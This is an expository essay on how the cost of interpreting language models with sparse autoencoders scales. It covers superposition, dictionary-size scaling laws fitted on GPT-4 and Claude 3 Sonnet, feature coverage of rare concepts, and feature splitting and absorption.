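# The cost of interpreting larger language models: dictionary size, compute and analyst labour

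## What is being interpreted, and what has to be paid for?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Researchers hope to use it to debug unexpected behaviour, correct models' false statements and keep AI agents from deceiving people.

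The early successes came on very small models. Elhage and colleagues studied networks of at most two layers, at a time when GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, already had 96. Tools for larger models now exist, but they take a lot of compute to build. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, built a set of them for Gemma 2, a family of Google models with up to 27 billion parameters, using more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

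### The target model

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The model that researchers want to explain is called the target model. It is nearly always a transformer, a network that turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between token positions. In "Marie Curie was born in", for instance, it can carry information about the name to the last word, where the model has to predict "Warsaw". The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the outputs of the MLP's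 neurons.

Neither part overwrites the vector that it receives. Each adds its output to it, a rule that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write in essentially this form for layer $l$:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \text{attention}_l + \text{MLP}_l$$

This running vector, one for each token position, is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token, and the most common example is the value of the residual stream at that layer. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers and a residual stream 3,584 numbers wide, so a 1,000-token document produces about 150 million numbers in the residual stream alone.

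The residual stream also has to carry the outputs of many more neurons than it has dimensions. According to Elhage and colleagues, a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the 25 layers below would together have 100 times as many.

### Superposition

Researchers mostly gave up reading such models one neuron at a time because so many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so an analyst learns very little from knowing that it is active.

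The leading explanation has been superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions. A feature here is a direction in activation space that ideally stands for one concept. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed the effect by training a small network to store five features in two dimensions and varying how often each feature was present. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

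The pentagon arrangement causes interference. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers on each of its two neighbours at cos 72°, about 0.31, where the true value is 0. It registers on the other two features at about −0.81, which a nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero can remove. The scheme works because features are rarely active together. If each feature is absent 90% of the time, independently of the rest, then when a given feature is active, the other four are all absent about two thirds of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

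The trade-off improves greatly with more dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $d$. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) summarises the picture as an ordering: active features ≪ neurons ≪ features. The second inequality makes the cost of interpretation harder to estimate, because it means that nobody can infer the number of features from the size of the model.

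Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models, and some researchers now dispute it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, for example, Cammarata finds that most neurons in modern language models are readable as they are. But most of the tools whose costs are known depend on the hypothesis.

### The dictionary

If features do not line up with neurons, researchers have to find the features' directions. They also have to work out, for each activation, which few of those directions are present and how strongly. The second task is hard even when the directions are known, because it means recovering a long list of feature strengths from a much shorter list of numbers. This is possible only because nearly all the strengths are zero, and even then the exact problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

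Bricken and colleagues used an approximation, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that learns to reconstruct activations from a few active features out of a large set. It can handle billions of activations, which classical methods struggle to do. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the target model itself cannot use. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the activations of an MLP with 512 neurons.

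For an activation $x$ of $d$ numbers and a dictionary size of $n$ features, the standard SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, define the encoder, in slightly longer symbols, as

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W(x - c) + b)$$

ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero. The vector $z$ has $n$ entries, one strength for each feature. The decoder turns these strengths back into an activation:

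$$\hat{x} = Vz + c$$

Each column of the matrix $V$ is the direction of one feature, and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation. Both matrices and the offsets $b$ and $c$ come out of training, which minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises bad rebuilding. The second charges for the total strength of the features in use and so pushes most of them to zero, with $\lambda$ setting the exchange rate between the two. It has a side effect: it also shrinks the features that ought to be active. Gao and colleagues avoid this with the TopK variant, which keeps the $k$ largest entries and zeroes the rest:

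$$z = \text{TopK}(W(x - c))$$

The loss then no longer includes the penalty term. Sparsity is the number of features active on one token, written $k$ when the researcher fixes it and L0 when it is an average that results from training.

A small example shows the machinery at work. Take the activation $x = (6, 3, 2, 1)$ and a dictionary of ten features with $k = 2$, and let the average activation and the offset $c$ both be zero. The encoder turns the four numbers into ten scores, say 0.4, −1, **6**, 0.9, 0, −0.3, **2**, 1.1, −1.8 and 0.5. TopK keeps the 6 and the 2, which belong to features 3 and 7. If feature 3 points along (½, ½, ½, ½) and feature 7 along (½, −½, ½, −½), the decoder gives

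$$\hat{x} = (3, 3, 3, 3) + (1, -1, 1, -1) = (4, 2, 4, 2)$$

The rebuilt vector falls short of the real one by (2, 1, −2, −1), which is the unexplained residual. Its squared entries add up to 10. Always predicting the mean, here zero, would give a squared error of 36 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 50. The reconstruction error is the first sum divided by the second, 10/50 = 0.2, so the explained variance is 80%. In practice, researchers average both sums over many tokens before dividing.

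If we add an eleventh feature that points along the missing vector, its score is √10, about 3.2, so it displaces feature 7. The rebuilt activation becomes (5, 4, 1, 2) and the error falls to 4/50 = 0.08. The larger dictionary fits the activation better with the same number of active features, but somebody now has one more feature to explain.

Real dictionaries have a far smaller share of their features active on each token than this one. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. A feature is dead if it does not activate on a large sample of text, in this case 10 million tokens, and alive otherwise. About 2% of the features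 in the smallest dictionary were dead, compared with about 65% in the largest, which means that much of the compute used for the largest went into training dead features.

A dictionary can have low reconstruction error without helping us understand the model. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with $k = 1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving every possible activation its own feature, without explaining anything.

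### The bills

Five kinds of cost come with this approach, and they respond to different things.

| Cost | Grows with the target model? | Grows with the dictionary? | Grows with the prompts studied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the target model to collect activations | Yes | Indirectly: larger dictionaries need more tokens | No |
| Training and storing dictionaries | Yes, through layers and width | Yes | No |
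| Tracing how features interact | Yes, through layers | Yes | Yes |
| Labelling features | Only through the dictionaries | Yes | No |
| Checking the labels | Only through the dictionaries | Yes | No |

To collect activations, researchers run billions of tokens of text through the target model and save its internal activations to disk. At four bytes per number, the activations for 8 billion tokens from one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes in all, because they calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than running the model again to regenerate them once. For the successor project, on Gemma 3, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much. This increase is a poor measure of how the cost scales, because the second project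 also covered more models and covered the 27-billion-parameter one at every layer instead of a few.

Training compute can grow in more ways than the other requirements. Templeton and colleagues note that, for activations of a given width, the compute needed to train one SAE rises with the number of features times the number of training steps. These two are linked. In Gao and colleagues' runs on GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training rose roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of features, so a dictionary ten times larger needed about four and a half times as much text. Researchers usually train a separate dictionary for each layer, and often for several places within a layer. Zhang and colleagues observe that layers, width and candidate features all increase as models get bigger.

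Tracing is the only step that must be repeated for every new prompt. The most direct way to test what a feature does is to change it, rerun the model and see how the output changes. This takes one run per feature, so testing every active feature on a 20-token prompt, with 100 active per token in each of 42 layers, would take 84,000 runs. Researchers can estimate the effects faster, but less accurately, from gradients. They can also replace SAEs with transcoders, dictionaries that imitate what an MLP does to its input. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in the technical paper for *Gemma Scope 2*, explain that with attention held fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder feature on another is linear, so an analyst can calculate it without rerunning the model. Cross-layer transcoders extend this approach by letting features write to all later layers, but their parameter count grows with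 the square of the number of layers.

All this produces numbered directions without labels. To label a feature, a person or an explainer model (a language model that writes descriptions) reads text on which the feature fires and describes what the examples have in common. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) prices three ways of doing this at about a third of a cent per feature with OpenAI's GPT-4o and about a fiftieth of a cent with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. At those rates, describing a dictionary of 34 million features once would cost on the order of $100,000 with GPT-4o or $6,000 with GPT-4o-mini.

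A feature's description can be wrong, so somebody has to check it, and checking can easily cost more than writing the description. In the older method, simulation, a language model uses the description to predict how strongly the feature fires on every token. In detection, the model judges only whether the feature fires somewhere in a passage, and in fuzzing, whether the highlighted tokens are the right ones. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found both at least five times cheaper than simulation. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), using these methods with an open model costs about $1,300 for 1.5 million features, or less than a tenth of a cent each, against about $200,000, or 13 cents each, for earlier methods with closed models. The result is a score for each description, and a person still has to decide whether descriptions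 of that quality explain anything about the model.

### Do the bills grow faster than the models?

In absolute terms the bills will certainly rise with larger models. What matters more is their size next to the cost of the models themselves, and a rough calculation helps to pin that down. The compute for training a transformer grows roughly as $L d^2 D$, where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the width of the residual stream and $D$ the number of training tokens. The compute for training one ordinary SAE per layer grows as $L d n T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens that the SAE trains on. Dividing the second by the first leaves

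$$\frac{n}{d} \times \frac{T}{D}$$

If dictionaries only have to grow in proportion to the width of the residual stream, and their training text in proportion to the model's, interpretation takes a constant share of the budget. Zhang and colleagues give 16 to 128 times the width as the usual dictionary size, but this is a convention that no one has shown to be sufficient. If larger models need dictionaries that grow faster than their width, the share can rise with each generation, and the geometry of superposition would allow dictionaries to grow much faster. Labelling appears to scale better because the work grows only with $L n$, but some of that work is human labour, which does not get cheaper when chips do. The question is therefore whether the compute and labour needed for interpretation grow faster than the models themselves.

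## How fast does a larger dictionary reduce reconstruction error, and what happens when the model grows?

Whether interpretation takes a constant share of the compute budget depends largely on how fast dictionaries have to grow with the target model. Nobody can count a model's features directly, so researchers usually estimate the dictionary size they need from reconstruction error. They train dictionaries of several sizes, fit a curve (a scaling law) to the errors, and read off how large a dictionary must be to reach a given error. In the ten-feature example above, one extra feature cut the error from 0.2 to 0.08. On GPT-4, going from 1 million features to 10 million lowers the error by only about 0.05.

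That figure comes from Gao and colleagues' scaling laws, the starting point for most later work. They collected activations from the residual stream five sixths of the way through GPT-4, on passages of 64 tokens, and rescaled each activation vector to the same length. They chose a late layer because they expected it to hold many features without being specialised for predicting the next token. They then trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on these activations, and did the same for GPT-2 small and a series of smaller models with GPT-4's architecture and training setup.

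### Two ways to decide when to stop training

Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries in two ways, one to find how good a dictionary can get with a given amount of compute, and the other to find how good a dictionary of a given size can get.

In the first, they fixed the compute and looked for the lowest error they could reach with it. This meant comparing small dictionaries trained for a long time with large ones trained briefly. The lowest error followed a power law in compute, except for the smallest dictionaries. In a pure power law, multiplying the compute by a given factor always multiplies the error by the same fraction, whatever the starting amount of compute.

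In the second regime, they trained each dictionary until its error had almost stopped falling, however much compute that took. This gives the best reconstruction their method can reach at that size. The best learning rate for training to convergence was about a quarter of the best one for a fixed compute budget. For practical work, they recommend stopping training somewhere between the two regimes.

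Larger dictionaries take longer to converge. The number of tokens needed grew roughly as $n^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 small and, as mentioned earlier, as $n^{0.65}$ on GPT-4. The cost of each token also grows in proportion to $n$, so the compute for training to convergence on GPT-4 grows as

$$n \times n^{0.65} = n^{1.65}$$

A dictionary ten times larger therefore costs about 45 times as much to train.

This rule has to fail eventually, and training will then take more compute than the rule predicts. Each token activates $k$ features, so with $T$ training tokens the average feature is active on $kT/n$ of them. If $T$ grows only as $n^{0.65}$, this number falls as $n^{-0.35}$. A dictionary 1,000 times larger would have about one-eleventh as many training examples per feature, and Gao and colleagues point out that the number would eventually approach zero. At some size, the training text will presumably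 have to grow at least as fast as the dictionary.

### The joint law for size and sparsity

For the converged dictionaries on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to both the dictionary size $n$ and the number of active features $k$. Here $L$ is the reconstruction error and not the number of layers:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

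The six fitted constants are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085.

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second does not contain $n$, so it sets a floor on the error however large the dictionary is. Gao and colleagues had expected no floor, since an arbitrarily large dictionary can reconstruct anything, but their curves fitted much better with one. They tentatively attributed it to parts of the activations that have little structure to exploit.

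The formula is easier to read with $k$ fixed. At $k = 32$, $\ln k$ is 3.466, and the constants combine as follows:

- the exponent on $n$ is −0.017 − 0.042 × 3.466 ≈ −0.163
- the multiplier in front is $e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \times 3.466}$ ≈ 1.49
- the floor is $e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \times 3.466}$ ≈ 0.20

So the law becomes

$$L(n, 32) \approx 1.49\, n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

The table below gives its predictions for three dictionary sizes. The last column applies the $n^{1.65}$ rule.

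| Dictionary size | Error above the floor | Total error | Explained variance | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.16 | 0.36 | 64% | 1 |
| 16 million | 0.10 | 0.30 | 70% | about 100 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 75% | about 90,000 |

The billion-feature row is far beyond the size of any dictionary Gao and colleagues trained. The 16-million row is also a prediction. They trained a dictionary of that size on 40 billion tokens but ran out of compute before it converged, so they could not include it in the converged series.

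The cost of halving the error above the floor follows from the exponent alone. If $m$ is the factor by which the dictionary has to grow, then $m^{-0.1626} = 1/2$, which gives

$$m = 2^{1/0.1626} \approx 71$$

Under the convergence rule, 71 times more features require $71^{1.65}$, or roughly 1,100, times more compute. If the training text had to grow in proportion to the dictionary, they would require about 5,000 times more. The total error would fall by much less than half, from 0.36 with 1 million features to about 0.28 with 71 million, because the error floor does not change.

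The dictionary must grow a lot to reduce the error, but how much depends on $k$, the number of active features. Because γ is negative, the error falls faster with dictionary size when $k$ is larger. At $k = 128$, the exponent is about −0.22 and the floor about 0.18, so halving the part of the error above the floor takes about 23 times as many features. The formula gives an error of about 0.28 for 1 million features at $k = 128$, which is lower than the error it gives for 16 million features at $k = 32$.

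Quadrupling $k$ reduces the number of features the dictionary needs, but anyone studying what the model does on one token then has four times as many active features to read. The law also holds only for small $k$, because rebuilding an activation becomes trivial once the number of active features approaches the number of dimensions. On GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, Gao and colleagues saw the trends start to break down at around 256 active features. At 512, many features were active on a large share of tokens and were noticeably harder to interpret.

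The exponent also depends on how researchers train the dictionary. At 128 active features, the TopK design had a steeper curve than the older ReLU design, so its advantage grew with size. Dead features matter too. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died in some of Gao and colleagues' test runs. They reduced this to 7% in the 16-million-feature dictionary, leaving about 15 million live features, partly by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and partly by adding a training term that uses dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed. Anthropic's 34-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had only about 12 million live features. A law fitted to dictionaries like Anthropic's would probably understate the benefit of size.

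So the figure of 71 is best treated as a result for one method at one layer of one model. Still, a newer measurement on a different model found similar gains. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) found that each doubling of the dictionary on Llama-3.1 8B added roughly 2 to 3 percentage points of explained variance between 16,000 and 128,000 features. The GPT-4 law gives about 3 points per doubling over the same range.

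### Anthropic's law for a fixed budget

Before training their largest dictionary on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues trained many smaller ones with different numbers of features and training steps to find the combination with the lowest loss at each level of compute. With the best combination, the loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. The best number of features and the best number of steps also grew as power laws, with features growing somewhat faster. The researchers used these trends to choose how long to train the largest dictionary, which had 34 million features.

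Compute is proportional to features times steps, and the best number of features grows somewhat faster with compute than the best number of steps. With 100 times more compute, the best plan is therefore to use a little more than ten times as many features and a little less than ten times as many steps. The GPT-4 convergence rule divides extra compute in a similar way, with $n$ growing as the 0.61 power of compute and tokens as the 0.39 power. This is weak support because the two results concern different questions, but both suggest that extra compute should go more into features than into text. Templeton and colleagues warn that the balance may change at higher budgets.

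Their loss also differs from the reconstruction error in the GPT-4 law because it adds the sparsity penalty to the squared error. It can therefore fall because the dictionary reconstructs activations more accurately, because it uses less total feature strength, or both. They used it because dictionaries with a low loss also tended to have interpretable features, though they describe it as an imperfect proxy. Their curve therefore doesn't show what it would take to halve the reconstruction error on Claude 3 Sonnet.

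### Is lower error in a larger dictionary a fair comparison?

Gao and colleagues doubt that reconstruction error is a fair way to compare dictionaries of different sizes. They argue that a larger dictionary has a looser information bottleneck, so it can reach a lower error more easily, whether or not its features are any better. People train an SAE to get its features, and the rebuilt activation is only a means to that end. This differs from a language model, where people want the predictions themselves, so a better prediction is an improvement whatever the size of the network.

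With $k = 32$, the encoder picks 32 features out of $n$. A dictionary of 1 million features offers about $2^{520}$ such sets, and one of 1 billion offers about $2^{840}$. The choice of active features can therefore carry up to 320 more bits about the activation in the larger dictionary, not counting the features' strengths. We should expect this extra capacity to reduce the error somewhat.

For this reason, Gao and colleagues call it "arguably unprincipled" to train SAEs for the best error at a given budget. Their objection also applies to the converged dictionaries, because they too differ in $n$. The scaling law can still describe error correctly, but an increase from 64% to 75% explained variance need not bring a proportional gain in understanding.

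There is some evidence that larger dictionaries also have better features. Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as telling whether a person in a text is still alive, and measured how well the best single feature performed each one. They also measured how many output tokens changed when they removed a feature, because they expected a natural feature to have a narrow effect. On GPT-2 small, larger dictionaries generally did better on both tests, and simple text patterns explained their features more accurately. Letting more features be active at once improved results on the first two tests but made the features harder to explain with simple text patterns, which is another reason to be wary of using a high $k$ to get low error.

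I think reconstruction error is usable for estimating how the resources needed to interpret a model grow with its size, as long as nobody assumes that equal error means equal understanding.

### Larger target models

All the numbers so far compare dictionaries of different sizes for the same model. Gao and colleagues also compared GPT-4-style models of increasing size, with $k$ fixed at 32. Larger models needed dictionaries with more features to reach the same error. The exponent was also worse, so each further improvement required a larger increase in dictionary size than for smaller models.

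A slightly worse exponent greatly increases the number of features needed. If a larger model had an exponent of −0.15 instead of −0.163, with the other numbers unchanged, it would need about 64 million features to match the error that 16 million features give at −0.163. Halving the part of the error above the floor would take about 100 times as many features, instead of 71 times.

This result matters more for estimating the compute and labour of interpretation than anything else in the paper, but the only evidence for it is one graph and two sentences about models whose sizes OpenAI did not disclose. Holding $k$ at 32 may also explain part of it. Thirty-two active features are 4% of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small and a smaller share of the dimensions in any wider model. Within GPT-4, a lower $k$ gives a worse exponent. If reconstruction depends on $k$ relative to the model's width, or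 to the number of concepts the model uses at once, then larger models would look worse at fixed $k$ even if their features were no harder to find. An analyst could then recover some of the loss by allowing more active features, but would have more to read per token.

GPT-2 small fits the pattern, with an exponent of about −0.26, so halving its reducible error takes only about 14 times as many features. But it differs from GPT-4 in much more than size, so the comparison adds little evidence about the effect of size.

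Newer measurements are mostly consistent with this. With equal dictionaries of 32,000 features and equal training budgets, Koriagin and colleagues reached an explained variance of 0.796 on Qwen3-1.7B and 0.743 on Qwen3-8B. If doubling the dictionary adds 2 to 3 percentage points of explained variance on these models, as it did on Llama, the larger model would need about two doublings to match the smaller one, or four times as many features for nearly five times as many parameters. This estimate is rough because the gain per doubling comes from a different model family.

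It is less clear how the exponent changes with model size. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to Google's public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Five sixths of the way through each model, at $k = 50$, fits without a floor gave exponents within about 0.03 of GPT-4's 0.181 (ignoring the minus signs). The GPT-4 fit included a floor, and omitting one makes the decline look slower, so the similar exponents may not mean that size hardly matters. At three layers of the 2B model, the researchers had enough dictionary sizes to include a floor, and the exponent was 0.38 to 0.40, about twice GPT-4's, which agrees with the claim that larger models scale worse. However, Google trained its million-feature dictionaries on only about a quarter of the text that the $n^{0.65}$ rule calls for, and undertraining the largest dictionaries can flatten a curve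 in much the same way as a real floor.

*Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) reports the opposite trend, with lower error on larger models, across existing SAEs for Pythia 70M, GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. But the share of features active at once was more than 100 times higher in the Gemma dictionary than in the Pythia one, and the paper attributes the trend to this difference.

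A better test would use the same dictionary sizes and sparsity on models from one family. McDougall and colleagues have already trained suitable dictionaries for five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. These are residual-stream SAEs with 16,000 to 1 million features, trained with the same sparsity targets and at similar relative depths. Using several values of $k$ for each model would also help separate the effect of model size from the effect of holding $k$ fixed.

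### How fast can dictionaries afford to grow?

The earlier calculation put interpretation's share of the compute budget at $(n/d) \times (T/D)$, where $d$ is the width of the model and $D$ its number of training tokens. If the convergence rule carries over to other models, $T$ grows as $n^{0.65}$, and the share grows as

$$\frac{n^{1.65}}{d\,D}$$

If developers make models deeper in proportion to their width and increase the training text in proportion to the number of parameters $N$, the width grows as $N^{1/3}$ and the denominator as $N^{4/3}$. The share then stays constant if the dictionary grows as about $N^{0.8}$. If developers keep the training text fixed instead, the share rises when the dictionary grows faster than about $N^{0.2}$.

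The Qwen3 estimate of four times the features for nearly five times the parameters means that the number of features grows as about $N^{0.9}$. That is slightly too fast under the first assumption and much too fast under the second. The estimate also covers only the growth needed to keep the error constant. Each halving of the error above the floor takes roughly 1,100 times as much compute.

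## How many features are needed to cover what a model knows?

Reconstruction error is averaged over many tokens, so a dictionary can score well on it and still lack features for most of the rare things the target model knows. Another way to estimate the required dictionary size is to take concepts the model clearly knows and check how many have their own feature. Templeton and colleagues did this for Claude 3 Sonnet.

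### Looking for London boroughs

They used their three dictionaries for the residual stream halfway through the model. Only alive features can cover a concept.

| Dictionary size | Share of dead features | Alive features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many alive ones.

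To test whether the features covered a concept, the researchers gave the model a phrase naming it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded the five most active features on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each feature responds to, and a human rater judged whether any explanation singled out the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing. An explanation that mentioned Feynman only as one example of a mid-20th-century physicist would fail, but one that said "especially Richard Feynman" would barely pass.

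Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. In the largest dictionary, which has 34 million features, the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, so a dozen or so apparently have none. The true share with features may be somewhat higher, since the test would miss a borough whose feature came sixth on the list.

The researchers then looked at what determines whether a concept gets a feature. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), choosing single-word names with few other meanings. They estimated how often each name occurs in text similar to the SAEs' training data by searching for it with a space on either side. This overcounts a few names, such as "lead".

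Frequency turned out to predict coverage well. Elements that the text mentions often almost always had features, and elements that it rarely mentions did not. Larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts, and the cut-off was roughly the same in all four categories. For each dictionary, a concept became more likely than not to have its own feature at a frequency slightly below

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of alive features}}$$

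For the largest dictionary, the cut-off frequency is a little less than once per 12 million tokens. The cut-off is gradual, so some rarer concepts have features and some more common ones do not. But when the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive features, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, offer a simple model in which this would happen. Suppose each concept is either present or absent, and a concept that is present adds 1 to the SAE's loss if it has no feature and a smaller amount $\lambda$ if it has one. Giving a feature to a concept that appears on a fraction $p$ of tokens then reduces the average loss per token by $p(1-\lambda)$. This reduction grows with $p$, so the best dictionary of $n$ features covers the $n$ most common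 concepts. If frequencies follow Zipf's law, the $n$th most common concept is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one, so the rarest concept covered has a frequency proportional to $1/n$.

### The price of a rare concept

The rule makes it possible to estimate the cost of covering a concept that occurs once per billion tokens. It needs about a billion alive features, compared with the 12 million in Anthropic's largest dictionary:

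$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{12{,}000{,}000} \approx 83$$

Templeton and colleagues point out that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, the training text must grow in proportion to the size of the dictionary. An SAE with 83 times the features would then need 83 times the text and about 7,000 times the compute, and it would cover only one place in one layer.

The convergence rule for GPT-4, under which training text grows only as $n^{0.65}$, would give a factor of about 1,500 instead. But that rule describes when the reconstruction error stops falling, which can happen long before the features stop changing. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, 50 million tokens gave almost the same reconstruction quality as 500 million, but only 29% of the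 features closely matched features from the largest run. With 5 million tokens, only 2% did. For rare concepts, a factor of 7,000 therefore seems the safer guess.

Better training could reduce the estimated 7,000-fold increase in compute. That estimate is based on 65% of features still being dead, so that a billion live features require a dictionary of nearly 3 billion. If only 7% were dead, as in OpenAI's largest GPT-4 dictionary, about 1.1 billion would be enough, and compute would grow about 2,700 times. But the dead share in Anthropic's dictionaries rose steeply with size, and if that continued, compute would grow more than 7,000 times.

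Templeton and colleagues also qualify the rule by noting that a concept without its own feature may still be present in the rebuilt activation as a combination of other features. For example, a dictionary with no feature for New York City could represent the city by combining a feature for large non-capital cities with one for places in New York state. An analyst who reads one feature at a time would not find the city, even though the information is there.

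The other caveat is that Anthropic trained the SAEs on text very similar to Claude's training data, so the results don't show whether a concept needs to be common in the model's training text or in the SAE's. The answer could greatly change the dictionary size needed. If only the SAE's text matters, researchers can choose text rich in the concepts they care about. A concept that occurs once per billion tokens on the web might occur once per 10 million in a specialised collection, and a dictionary of Anthropic's size would then probably cover it. If rare concepts are also hard to find because the model represents them less distinctly, choosing the text would help less.

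Some evidence suggests that the features an SAE learns depend on the text it is trained on. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs on five collections of text and found that any two SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their features. But SAEs can differ even when trained on identical text, so the choice of collection doesn't explain all of this variation.

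Templeton and colleagues have no estimate of the total number of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They think the model probably has orders of magnitude more features than they found, and that finding every feature at every layer with current methods would take more compute than training the model did.

### Splitting and absorption

Many of the extra features in a larger dictionary divide up concepts that a smaller dictionary already had, which researchers call feature splitting. Anthropic's smallest dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven, each more specific than the original. Other extra features are new, such as a group of earthquake features in the two larger dictionaries that has no apparent counterpart in the smallest.

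Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, distinguished the two cases by adding a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measuring the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the feature duplicates information the smaller dictionary already had. Testing every combination would take too much compute, so they used the similarity between feature directions as a shortcut. In GPT-2 small, for example, a dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and no feature in a dictionary of 768 had a similar direction.

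*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) showed that when a dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the features in the larger one represent new concepts. The rest mostly represent concepts the smaller dictionary already covered, with fewer features active at once. They can still be useful. A feature for the borough of Ealing might well split off from one for London, which would rightly count as progress in the coverage study. But the number of features in a dictionary is therefore a poor guide to how many separate concepts it represents.

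Feature absorption is more troublesome, because it damages features that seem to work. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in one of Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B that fires on words starting with S. It looks reliable, but it doesn't fire on "short". The dictionary has a separate feature for "short", whose direction includes a small component of "starts with S". This component is about a fifth as large as in the main feature, but the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so the component contributes a similar amount. When the researchers removed it, the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on how the model spelled the word.

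This happens because the sparsity penalty favours using fewer active features. Every use of "short" is also a use of a word starting with S, so an SAE that represents both facts separately needs two active features. It can get the same reconstruction with one by building the S direction into the "short" feature and switching off the general "starts with S" feature. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only alongside another, the SAE learned a general feature that stayed off whenever the more specific one was active.

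They found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. This complicates the coverage study, because a feature can match a concept and still fail to fire on some of its instances. Catching every instance requires finding all the specialised features that have absorbed part of the concept, and the study's procedure does not look for them. For a concept such as deception, the missed instances could be the important ones.

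Absorption can be reduced at a fairly low price. Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE, which is named after Russian nesting dolls. In their main experiment it has 65,536 features, and the first 2,048 have to reconstruct the activation on their own. So do the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720, as well as the full set. The training loss adds up the errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

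Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the activation rebuilt from the first $m$ features, and another small term revives dead features. If the first 2,048 features include one for "starts with S" but not one for "short", the "starts with S" feature has to fire on the word "short", because no other feature at the smallest size can supply that part of the activation.

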